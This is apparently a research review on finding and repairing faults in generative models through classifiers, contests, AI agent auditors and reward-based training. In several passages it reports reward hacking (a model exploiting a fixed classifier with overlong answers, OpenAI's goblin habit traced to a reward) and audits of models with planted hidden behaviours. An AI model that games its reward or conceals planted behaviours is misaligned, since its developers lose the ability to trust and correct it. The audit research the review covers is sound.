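$$\text{JS}=\tfrac12\sum_c P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{M(c)}+\tfrac12\sum_c Q(c)\ln\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}$$

The divergence between two groups is 0 if their shares in each cluster are identical and about 0.69 if they have no cluster in common. Two groups of real users with similar goals had a divergence of 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The best simulators had divergences of 0.246 on coding (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 0.411 on writing (UserLM-8b, which had an advantage because it was trained on WildChat).

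The researchers drew their list of faults from the clusters in which one group greatly outnumbered the other. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro was good at imitating users who ask for alternatives, reject a proposed solution or point out errors. It rarely reproduced terse, businesslike users who give orders. It also added behaviour that real users seldom show, including effusive thanks, greetings and farewells. The list comes from the same conversations as the clusters, so a developer should check it on new conversations.

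Some of the gap may be an artefact. WildChat's users talked to older OpenAI models, while the simulators talked to a 2026 Qwen model. People who get worse answers probably complain more. Comparing WildChat users with each other does not reveal this effect, but running the simulators with the original chatbot would. The simulators also had to signal when a conversation was over, which may have encouraged the farewells, whereas real users can just leave.

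The result also depended on what the researchers measured. When they clustered the users' messages instead of the descriptions, GPT-5.4's divergence on coding fell from 0.248 to 0.070. Those clusters probably reflected mainly the subject of the conversation, which was the same for both groups because the simulator had the real user's goal.

Mehri and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by combining simulators in pairs, choosing one of the two at random for each conversation. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced the divergence on coding to 0.226, which is still eight times the divergence between two groups of real users. Some improvement is automatic, because the divergence of a half-and-half mixture can never exceed the average of its members' divergences if the clusters stay the same. A fairer test is whether the mixture beats its better member, which happened for 6 of 11 pairs on coding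 and 7 of 11 on writing, generally when the two simulators behaved differently. The researchers did not try to correct the faults they had found, for example by telling Gemini to stop thanking the chatbot and measuring again.

### Having a language model describe the difference

Mehri and colleagues used lists of distinctive words to work out what the simulators got wrong. A language model can instead describe the distinguishing features directly. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) introduced a method in which GPT-3 reads five texts from each of two sets and proposes differences, and a second model checks the proposals on more texts. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) added an instruction about the kind of difference the user wants to find.

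Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, use stricter checks. They compare a model with an altered version of it in four steps:

1. Both versions answer the same prompts, sorted into groups by subject.
2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes down one hypothesis about how the two versions differ.
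3. A judge, also a language model, receives the hypothesis and single answers to prompts that the first model has not seen. Without knowing which version wrote an answer, it scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one version rather than the other.
4. A statistical test checks whether the two versions' scores differ in the direction that the hypothesis predicts.

Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of hypotheses guards against lucky successes, but it also rejects many true hypotheses. Pope and colleagues instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

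$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\times 0.05$$

It accepts the *k* hypotheses with the smallest p-values, and on average no more than about 5% of those should be flukes. With 135 hypotheses, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0004 if it is the only one to pass, but the hundredth smallest only has to be below 0.037. This is the better choice for organisers who can tolerate a few false reports.

To check the procedure, the researchers instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personalities and ran the procedure four times for each. Every run produced at least one accepted hypothesis that named the personality. Nearly all the hypotheses passed the statistical test, but only about 65% of the prompt groups yielded one that named the personality. Most of the others described something related but vaguer. A description that passes the test therefore helps to separate the two versions, but it may still be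 imprecise or partly wrong.

The researchers then examined three models that people had altered for practical reasons. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs.

| Alteration | Statements about personality and values (135) | Openings of articles about people and groups (50) | Questions that invite common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
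| Editing ten facts in the model | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Making the model forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited model, for example, had unexpected faults. One of the edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, and afterwards the model's outputs kept turning to the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. The model was also more likely to justify harm. A standard test that compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" had shown almost no change. Testing all 200 hypotheses cost around $18, or about $0.09 each.

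Pope and colleagues take the zero in the last row as evidence that the procedure doesn't invent differences. That is encouraging, but the model had changed, so the zero could also mean that the procedure missed a difference. Comparing two batches of answers from an unaltered model would be a cleaner test, because every accepted hypothesis would be a false alarm.

A method with a low false-alarm rate can still miss many faults. Kempf and colleagues also tested a model trained to assume that its user is a woman, and neither of their two methods detected the assumption. One method had a language model compare the answers, and the other looked for differences in another network's internal features as that network read the answers. The assumption never appeared openly in the answers, because few of the prompts gave it a chance to. The methods instead detected side effects of the training, such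 as shorter and sometimes unfinished answers.

For each hypothesis, Kempf and colleagues report a frequency *f*, which is the share of answer pairs in which the behaviour distinguishes the two models, and an accuracy *a*, which is how often it then points to the right one. The altered model shows the behaviour more often than the other by roughly

$$f(2a-1)$$

For the harmful financial advice, the product is 3.4% × 1, or 3.4 percentage points. A slight difference in tone that appears in every pair and points to the right model 51.7% of the time gives the same product. Organisers should therefore ask how often a difference appears and how reliably it points to the right model, and not rank descriptions by the product.

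Kempf and colleagues suggest using these methods to check models before release, and one of their experiments resembles such a check. They compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview and found changes that Google had not documented. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. The methods worked, but most of the differences they found were harmless.

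The same steps should work for images if the models that propose and judge can read them. Such models would probably miss fine pixel traces and describe visible things such as clocks or hands, which could help a developer looking for visible mistakes.

### AI agents as entrants

If a language model can propose and test descriptions for a few cents each, a developer might not need a crowd. AI agents, which write and run code on their own, already do well on old Kaggle contests. Dalpha's *Cobra Agent* reports medal-level scores in 79% of 75 past contests, with 24 hours for each. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports medal-level scores in six of seven selected contests, using a model that anyone can download.

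Results on old contests may be too high, since winning solutions are often online and a model may have trained on them. Results also depend on what counts as a fair attempt. On 9 of the 75 contests, *Praxist* (2026) discarded what had been its best attempt, along with everything that attempt had built on, and used a "clean" agent's entry instead. This lowered the medal on four of the nine.

New contests are a better test. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day contest in which 29 teams could use any AI tools. The organisers designed the data to reward knowledge of fields such as insurance and health care, and hid some of the important information in images and documents. Three agents that later worked alone on the same 17 problems would have ranked 9th, 10th and 11th. Luo and colleagues conclude that human expertise remains essential.

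The comparison is less clear because the agents had ten minutes per problem, while the teams had ten days. But a team scored zero on every problem it skipped, which pulled the median score down to 0.156 out of 1 and helped any agent that entered every problem. The agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models now outperform.

Agents have since beaten people in other contests. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder* reports that an OpenAI model scored 8,300 points in a programming final, and the best human scored 4,300. The model also solved two problems that no human finalist solved. In a March 2026 Kaggle contest on predicting which telephone customers would leave, the winner guided AI agents that helped produce 850 models, then combined 150 of them, according to an account NVIDIA published. Agents can probably produce strong classifiers for a contest on generated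 text too, but the developer can't learn what to repair from a strong classifier alone.

Automated audits come closer to what the developer needs, because the agent has to name the fault. In the study by Sheshadri and colleagues, the agent named the planted behaviour in 58% of runs with its best tool. Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately but did not help the agent. The agent used them too little, could not tell the evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion.

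Some of the planted behaviours may also be too weak for a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller models released with that study. Only seven showed their behaviour in more than half of their answers to prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the unaltered model. The 58% comes from larger models, so this result does not directly affect it, but anyone reusing the smaller models should first check that they show the planted behaviour.

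A faster test still misses prompts that nobody thought to include. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) accepts that automated attackers find more weaknesses than people on standard tests, faster and at lower cost. It objects that these results provide no evidence about groups of users whom the tests leave out.

### Whether many agents find as much as many people

Suppose a model has 20 faults. An agent finds the same ten in every run and never finds the others, so a hundred copies still find ten. Now suppose that each of a hundred people has only a 3% chance of finding any given fault, independently of the others. One person finds 0.6 faults on average, but the chance that at least one of them finds a particular fault is

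$$1-0.97^{100}\approx 0.95$$

so together they find about 19. The agent is far better than any one of the people, and the crowd is still better than a hundred agents. Real copies vary more than this and real people are less independent, so the comparison depends on how varied each group's ideas are.

The closest evidence comes from *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 73 social scientists and 25 language models which properties of an academic paper, such as its field or the share of women among its authors, best predict that it discusses racial or gender inequality. They scored the predictions from −1 to 1 against a machine-learning analysis of the papers. For single properties in the task about race, individual people averaged 0.411 and individual models 0.416. Pooling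 the predictions raised the scores to 0.584 for the people and 0.475 for the models. The people's predictions were on average 86% more diverse, and their pooled advantage remained when the two groups were the same size.

The advantage did not hold for pairs of properties in the task about race, where the pooled models scored 0.528 and the pooled people 0.348, though that difference could be due to chance. People and models also overlooked some of the same things. The share of female authors was among the best predictors of whether a paper discussed race, but only 18 of the 98 participants chose it correctly. The machine-learning analysis found it because it worked from the data rather than from expectations, which is a good reason to have entrants train classifiers before they write descriptions.

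Studies of creative tasks also find less variety among language models than among people. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), separate sessions with a model produced more similar product ideas than separate people did. Giving each copy a different personality helps only partly. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) gave models the backgrounds of its human writers, and the best model produced 75.3% of the people's diversity on a task about metaphors. More random settings increased variety but made the text less fluent.

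Using models from several companies may not be enough either, since *IDEAFix* (2026) found that their ideas also converge. Using several models works a little better for finding errors. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used several to look for mistakes in a set of test problems for AI agents, and different models were good at finding different kinds of mistake. But all 12 confirmed mistakes were found during the audit, so the study doesn't show how many mistakes all the models missed.

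Varied conclusions are not necessarily better. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) compared agents with 29 teams of human analysts who had studied whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The agents' conclusions formed two tight clusters and the analysts' were more spread out, but at most one answer to such a question can be right. In a contest, wrong descriptions do less harm because the organisers test each one on fresh outputs.

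None of these studies counted the features that people and agents found in the same generated text. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) suggests a way to do so. It judges whether an agent's approach is new by comparing it with the public notebooks for ten past Kaggle contests. Organisers could compare agents' feature descriptions with people's in the same way, provided they kept some human entrants from using AI. Otherwise the two groups would overlap, and if most entrants relied on the same few models, the human entries would be less varied.

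For now, it seems sensible to run agents before the contest opens, because they are cheap and would find many of the obvious differences. The organisers could then publish a list of those differences, remove them from both sets of data where possible, and pay people only for confirmed differences that are not on the list.

### Keeping an unreleased model confidential

Entrants need only the outputs, as in the European Space Agency's contest, but publishing them can reveal what an unreleased model can do and let rivals train their own models on them. The model with the most differences in Pope and colleagues' study was a Llama model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The training gave it step-by-step reasoning and apparently also DeepSeek's greater caution about harm.

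A contest can limit this risk by publishing relatively little. Mehri and colleagues trained their classifiers on 5,000 simulated conversations per task, and a contest could start with about as many short answers. It can leave out the model's reasoning, which is especially useful to a rival, and avoid prompts that reveal new abilities. The organisers should keep the outputs for the final tests private, which they need to do anyway to prevent leakage. Removing the model's name from its answers would help hide whose model it is, if the organisers treat the reference answers the same way.

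The harmful answers that most need attention may be the least suitable to publish. If the organisers filter dangerous instructions out of the model's outputs, they must apply the same filter to the reference, but contestants still won't be able to find faults in the answers that were removed. A small group with suitable training could examine those answers separately. The organisers also need to check prompts from real users for personal details.

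Organisers could also admit only vetted entrants who sign a confidentiality agreement. Kaggle profiles show each member's tier, rank and medals, and *Stranded Credentials* (2026) draws on a public archive of 18.7 million submissions, so organisers could check a candidate's record. But Kaggle awards medals for prediction, and this contest also needs people who can explain what they found. Choosing only medal winners would produce a group with similar skills and lose the variety that justifies using a crowd. The organisers should reserve places for doctors, lawyers, teachers and speakers of less common languages, and pair them with people who can build classifiers.

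Organisers can also keep all the data on their own servers and run the entrants' programs there, as the SAFE video contest did. That prevents copying, but entrants who can't read any of the outputs will struggle to describe what is wrong with them. As a compromise, organisers can let entrants read a few hundred outputs and run the entrants' programs on the rest themselves.

Entrants want credit for their work, and outsiders need to be able to check that the developer acted on it. The agreement could require entrants to keep their findings confidential until the model's release or a fixed date, whichever comes first, and then let them publish their descriptions. Without the fixed date, a developer that cancelled or delayed the release could keep the findings secret. Descriptions of dangerous faults might need to wait until a fix is ready.

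Time may be the tightest constraint. The space agency's contest lasted three months, which is a long time to delay a finished model. A shorter contest is possible, since Luo and colleagues' took ten days and still attracted 80 participants. The developer will probably keep changing the model during the contest, and entrants' classifiers may stop working on the new version. The entrants' descriptions will still be usable, because the organisers can measure the same properties in new answers from each version.

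## Repairing a generator with what a classifier found

A developer can learn from a confirmed description what is wrong with a generator's output, but not why. OpenAI had to work out both when its chatbots began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the company traced this odd habit to the chatbots' training and what it changed. OpenAI found the habit without a contest. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal habits. The work after that was much the same as it would be for a contest entry.

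### From a report to a cause

The developer first measures how common the feature is in outputs that weren't used to find it. OpenAI counted words in ChatGPT's answers and found that the use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. If the words were still rare, the increase would have been hard to detect from a classifier's accuracy.

Counts from live traffic can also rise because the users have changed, for example if more of them want help with fantasy games. Giving both versions the same prompts rules out this cause.

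The developer can then remove the feature from both sets of data and retrain the classifiers. A word can simply be deleted, but removing a quantity such as length means choosing items so that both sets have the same spread of lengths. A fall in accuracy, like the one Trost and colleagues saw when they left out their randomness features, shows that the classifiers needed the feature. If accuracy stays the same, the new classifiers may just be using other differences. The result shows how much of the detectable difference depends on the feature, but the developer shouldn't use it to decide whether to repair the feature.

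That decision depends on what the generator is for. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, generated pictures of melanoma, a skin cancer, because programs that detect it have too few real examples to train on. Two dermatologists could tell the generated pictures from real ones with 66.5% accuracy. Adding the generated pictures to the training data still raised a melanoma detector's AUC from 0.925 to 0.945 on real pictures it had not trained on. Whatever the dermatologists noticed did not stop the pictures from being useful for training, but it might matter if someone used them to teach medical students.

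OpenAI considered a single mention of a goblin harmless, but the mentions became more common with each new model, so the company looked for the cause. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average non-Nerdy response.

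This pointed to the training for that personality. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The company compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words, and in 76.2% of the data sets it checked, the reward for a nerdy style was higher for the answers with them. Mentions also rose during training by nearly the same proportion whether or not the model had instructions to be nerdy, so the habit had spread beyond that personality.

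A classifier's density ratios can help find a generator's faults when there is no known feature, such as a word, to count. *Kicking it Off(-shell) with Direct Diffusion* (2023) looks for clusters of particle events with extreme ratios. Very large ratios mark events the generator produces too rarely, and very small ones mark events it produces too often. The pattern also gives a clue to the kind of fault. When Das and colleagues blurred the masses of simulated jets, the jets with very small ratios were at both ends of the mass range, where blurring had put too many. Deleting the heavy jets had produced large ratios instead.

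### Reweighting and rejecting outputs

The quickest repair is to correct the generator's output without changing the generator. The developer weights each generated item by the density ratio *w* = *D*/(1 − *D*), where *D* is the classifier's probability that the item is real. The table shows this for an imaginary generator of medical scans that makes too few scans with a common tumour and none with a rare one.

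| Kind of scan | Share of real scans | Share of generated scans | *D* | Weight | Weighted count per 1,000 generated scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 78% | 90% | 0.464 | 0.867 | 780 |
| Common tumour | 20% | 10% | 0.667 | 2 | 200 |
| Rare tumour | 2% | 0% | 1 | Infinite | 0 |

The common tumour now has the right count, but the weighted counts add up to only 980. The missing 20 are the rare tumours. No weight can restore them because there are no scans of them to multiply.

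A generator that almost never makes a kind of item is nearly as hard to correct. If one generated scan in 5,000 showed the rare tumour, its weight would be 100. The count would then be right on average, but it would consist of a single picture counted a hundred times. Diefenbacher, Eren and colleagues (2020), in *DCTRGAN*, work out the cost. To estimate how common a kind of item is as precisely as *N* real items would allow, a developer needs

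$$N_{\text{generated}} = N \times w$$

generated items. That means twice as many for the common tumour and a hundred times as many for the rare one.

Weights work for calculating averages, but they don't improve any single item, and a chatbot's user receives only one answer. *Know What You Don't Flow* (2026) notes that physicists also have to remove the weights before using the events in an experiment. One way to remove them is rejection, which keeps each item with a probability proportional to its weight. In the example, the developer would keep every scan with a common tumour and 43.3% of the healthy ones. That leaves 490 of the 1,000 scans, with the right ratio of 78 healthy scans to 20 with a common tumour.

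Diefenbacher and colleagues tried reweighting on simulated particle showers, using 500,000 from a generator and 177,000 from the detailed simulator Geant4. They report much better accuracy without a large loss of statistical precision. But the generator's showers also contained artificial patterns, and a classifier given all 27,000 detector cells could use these to recognise the showers without learning the physics. The showers it scored highest were then not necessarily the most realistic. The researchers flipped the showers at random and stopped training after one pass through the data, because longer training made the classifier more sensitive to the patterns. So the classifier that would win a contest may be a poor choice for reweighting.

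The weights are therefore worth checking before relying on them. *Functional anatomy of Pythia-Herwig differences with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2026), which compares two particle simulators, treats its classifier's ratios as approximations and tests whether they make one simulator's events resemble the other's. The generator also has to be reasonably good to start with. In *Encoding off-shell effects in top pair production in Direct Diffusion networks* (2024), reweighting brought events closer to the target, but it worked properly only after a generator had moved them most of the way.

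*Know What You Don't Flow* also uses the weights to define a corrected distribution and trains a new generator on it, so the new generator's events need no weights. This works only if the classifier is easier to train than the generator, which is usually a fair assumption.

### Steering a diffusion model

Because a diffusion model makes a picture in many small steps, a classifier can correct the picture while it is taking shape. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Refining Generative Process with Discriminator Guidance in Score-based Diffusion Models*, call this discriminator guidance. (A discriminator is a classifier that separates real from generated items.)

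At every step, the model estimates the direction in which the noisy picture would become more probable. Its estimate fits its own output better than it fits real pictures. The ideal correction is the gradient, or direction of steepest increase, of the logarithm of the density ratio:

$$\nabla\log p_t(x) = \nabla\log q_t(x) + \nabla\log\frac{D_t(x)}{1-D_t(x)}$$

Here *p*ₜ and *q*ₜ are the densities of real and generated pictures after adding step *t*'s level of noise, and *D*ₜ comes from a classifier trained on pictures with that much noise. The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right and the classifier supplies the second.

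Guidance can sometimes correct a generator when reweighting cannot. In a two-dimensional example by Kim and colleagues, the real points formed two clusters and the generator put its points in two entirely different places. With guidance, the points ended up in the right clusters. This works because noise spreads both sets of points until they overlap, so the classifier can provide a direction towards the real ones. Getting a generator to produce a rare tumour that it leaves out would be harder, because the classifier would need enough real examples to learn what the tumour looks like.

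On ImageNet, guidance lowered the FID from 2.27 to 1.83, close to the 1.68 of a separate set of real pictures. Recall, which measures how much of the variety in real pictures the generator covers, rose from 0.57 to 0.64. On CIFAR-10, the FID fell from 2.03 to 1.77. Generating the training pictures for the CIFAR-10 classifier took an hour and training it took ten minutes, whereas training the diffusion model had taken 480 hours.

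The guided pictures may be easy to recognise despite these numbers. The CIFAR-10 generator was EDM, and You and colleagues' classifiers easily recognised EDM's pictures at a similarly low FID.

Guidance can also make the output worse, as Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) show in *Improving Discriminator Guidance in Diffusion Models*. The usual training method checks the classifier's values, but guidance uses their slope. If the only error in the classifier's estimate of the log density ratio is a ripple of 0.01 × sin(1000*x*), the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope can be wrong by 10. Overfitting produces such ripples. It does the most damage when the generated pictures are already close to the real ones, which is when a developer would want to make a small correction. The paper proposes training the classifier on the slope as well, and reports better pictures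 on three image collections.

Guidance leaves the fault in the generator, so the classifier must run for every new picture. *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (2025) avoids this extra computation by training the generator itself on an objective like a classifier's.

### Training the generator on the classifier's score

Generative adversarial networks train the generator on a classifier's output. Developers can now train a finished model in a similar way, using reinforcement learning with the classifier's score as the reward.

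Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RealGen*, did this to FLUX.1-dev, an image generator whose people tend to have oily, overly smooth skin. Their reward had three parts. Forensic-Chat, a language model that can read images, looked for visible faults. OmniAID, a specialised detector, looked for traces that people can't see. A third program checked that the picture matched the prompt, so that the generator could not improve its score by ignoring what the user wanted. For each picture, the researchers put the three scores on the same scale and added them:

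$$A = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_k)}$$

The mean and standard deviation come from the other pictures in the batch. Training then made the generator more likely to produce pictures with a high total. The table shows the results without the prompt-rewriting program that Ye and colleagues also built.

| Measure | Used in the reward? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
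| Forensic-Chat's probability of "real" | Yes | 40.9% | 70.6% |
| OmniAID's probability of "real" | Yes | 21.3% | 37.9% |
| Probability of "real" from another detector, Effort | No | 14.9% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5's realism score | No | 43.0 | 92.8 |
| How often GPT-5 preferred the picture to a real photo | No | 12.6% | 43.4% |

The rows marked "No" are more trustworthy because the generator did not train on those scores. They suggest that the pictures improved. However, GPT-5 produced the scores in two of those rows, and Effort still rated the average picture as more likely fake than real. None of these scores comes from a classifier trained on the new generator's own pictures, which would be a much harder test.

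In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the same principle to make small language models answer more like GPT-5-Chat, whose answers served as the reference data. A classifier learned to score GPT-5-Chat's answers above the small model's, and the small model learned to raise the classifier's score for its own answers. In grading by GPT-4o, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 48.7 before this training and 50.8 after it. The model scored 49.2 after ordinary training on the same reference answers, and GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7.

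### Passing the test without fixing the fault

Chi and colleagues also tried training against a fixed classifier. After about 300 steps, the small model had learned to exploit it by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, quite unlike GPT-5-Chat's. When they kept updating the classifier, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

The main danger in using a classifier to repair a generator is that the generator may score better without the fault being removed. The classifier only approximates the difference between real and generated data, so the generator can also raise its score by producing outputs that are unlike the classifier's training examples but that it happens to classify as real. The score alone doesn't distinguish this from a repair.

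A generator without a neural network can have the same problem. In *SecretFan*, Plein, Turcotte and colleagues (2026) wanted to replace private tables, such as bank or health records, with invented ones. Their generator writes random rows in the right format and mutates the promising ones. Its only access to the private records is through the outputs of a classifier trained on them.

The first classifiers were 96% to 98% accurate. The program then collected generated rows that the chosen classifier called real until it had enough of them or the classifier's accuracy fell to about 50%. An accuracy of 50% is not evidence that the remaining rows are realistic, because the program discarded every row that the classifier called fake. A classifier that calls all the remaining rows real, and nearly all the real rows too, will be right about half the time. When Plein and colleagues trained new classifiers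 on the remaining rows, these could still detect differences. Their accuracy was only slightly lower than before, though the paper gives no figure.

Several rounds of this improved the data but left some important faults. In a table of students' grades, a model trained on real rows predicted other real grades with an R² of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. A model trained on generated rows scored 0.27 on real grades but 0.97 on other generated rows, so the generated grades were probably too predictable. The generated records differ from the real ones partly by design, to protect privacy, but a table with the wrong relationships between its columns is of little use for studying grades.

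Updating the classifier helps, and researchers have found several ways to do it. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) retrain the reward model when generated pictures score higher on average than the reference pictures, which they take as a sign that the generator is exploiting the reward. They use the reference pictures as good examples and the generated ones as bad.

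A classifier that trains only on the latest output can stop detecting old faults. Suppose a chatbot stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer. The classifier soon sees only refusals, so it no longer learns to penalise invented facts, and the chatbot can start inventing them again. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) therefore take half of the classifier's training examples from earlier versions of the model. Compared with using only new examples, this raised the trained models' results by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points, and the classifier's accuracy dipped below chance once instead of six times.

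A classifier trained for a long time can also begin to miss flaws in a generator's output. Diefenbacher and colleagues trained their shower generator against two identical networks and reset one of them after every pass through the data. The reset network could detect certain artificial patterns that the continuously trained one could miss.

### Changing the cause

All the repairs described so far need only a score for each item. They work even if nobody can say what the classifier detects, which is useful because many contest winners were large networks that nobody could explain. But the developer never learns what caused the fault, and the same cause may damage the next model.

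OpenAI had a word to search for, "goblin", so it could count how often it appeared in each personality's answers, compare the rewards for answers with and without it, and look for it in the training data. A classifier that rated an answer 83% likely to come from GPT-5.1 would not have made these checks possible. Such a classifier could be run over the training data, but it would flag any text that resembled the model's output, for whatever reason.

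OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered those words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor, although it never had a Nerdy setting. For that model, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex. A shallow repair like this is a sensible stopgap until the next round of training allows a better one.

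The serial correlation in the DNA study just as directly suggests a structural change to a generator. A programmer could give neighbouring sites similar speeds, which even Zeng's improved alignment simulation may not do.

A good description of an error doesn't always identify its cause, though. The rat poison error in Hausa, for example, has competing explanations. The most convincing check is to change only the suspected cause, retrain the model and measure the feature. OpenAI's evidence about the reward is strong, but its account gives no goblin count for a model trained entirely after the change, so it doesn't show how well the repair worked.

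Descriptions are useful for the shallower repairs too. If 20% of real items have a feature and only 10% of generated ones do, a developer can give the generated items with the feature a weight of 2 and the rest a weight of 0.89, without using a classifier.

### Testing the repaired generator

The developer should reserve some classifiers and confirmed features for testing only, as Ye and colleagues did with Effort and GPT-5. The reserved classifiers should differ in design and input from the ones used in training, because networks built on the same pretrained model may share the same weaknesses. They also become less reliable as tests with repeated use. A developer who tries 20 versions and picks the one that does best on the reserved classifiers has begun to train on them, so it makes sense to leave a few unused until the end, as a contest does with its private leaderboard.

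As with Zeng's alignments, the failure of old classifiers is not enough to show that the repair worked. The developer also needs to publish outputs from the repaired version and rerun the contest with classifiers trained on the new data. The new contest could be short, or a few AI agents could do the first round.

Even a successful repair may barely lower the new classifiers' accuracy, because a rare fault contributes very little to it. A generator whose output was 99% recognisable may remain so. The developer therefore has to measure the repaired feature itself, along with all the other confirmed features and how well the generator performs its task.

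Those other measurements matter because repairing one feature can damage another. Mao and colleagues trained an image generator to write legible text in its pictures. Accuracy on the text rose from 0.58 to 0.91, but human judges found the pictures less attractive. Adding a reward for resemblance to a reference picture kept the accuracy at 0.91, and the judges preferred the look of these pictures in 85.3% of comparisons with pictures from the generator trained only for text accuracy. A reward based on people's preferences made the pictures more attractive but lowered their quality.

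The reference data can also introduce faults. Mao and colleagues made their reference pictures with another generator, Qwen-Image, which Ye and colleagues criticise for overly smooth skin. A generator trained to match those pictures could learn to produce the same smooth skin, and every classifier that used the pictures as its standard would score this as an improvement.

Even deleting a word from the training data can remove useful text. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics along with goblins, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A filter that removed every mention of a creature would have removed those too.

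### Realism and detectability

Some repairs make generated content harder to recognise without improving it. Ye and colleagues describe their training as teaching the generator to "escape" detectors, and Kim and colleagues name deepfakes as a risk of discriminator guidance. A better score can therefore help fraudsters make convincing fakes as well as help honest users make natural-looking portraits.

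The two aims are easier to separate when the developer knows which feature is changing. Anyone looking at a portrait benefits if its skin stops looking oily, but viewers don't benefit in the same way from the removal of traces that only a program can detect. Trapeznikov and colleagues suggest that generated videos lack the noise of a real camera. A developer could add artificial noise, but the shadows and faces would be no more accurate, and a newsroom trying to identify fake videos would lose a clue.

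For generators whose output reaches the public, it seems best to repair the faults that affect what people see, hear or read, and to leave harmless traces alone. In RealGen's case, that would mean rewarding the generator for Forensic-Chat's verdict but not OmniAID's. A detector meant for visible faults may also pick up invisible traces, so the separation would be imperfect. A developer could check for this by testing whether other detectors become less accurate on pictures that look no better to people.

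Contest organisers face a similar choice when they publish the findings. A list of invisible traces helps people build detectors, but forgers can also use it to learn what to remove. The organisers could publish the visible faults and share the traces only with people who work on detection.

The conflict hardly arises in science. Simulated particle showers aren't meant to deceive physicists, and a shower that no classifier can distinguish from Geant4's would be very useful. Whether the conflict arises also depends on the reference data. A chatbot that becomes harder to tell from a set of expert-approved medical answers is probably giving better advice, but one that becomes harder to tell from a person may only be getting better at imitating people.
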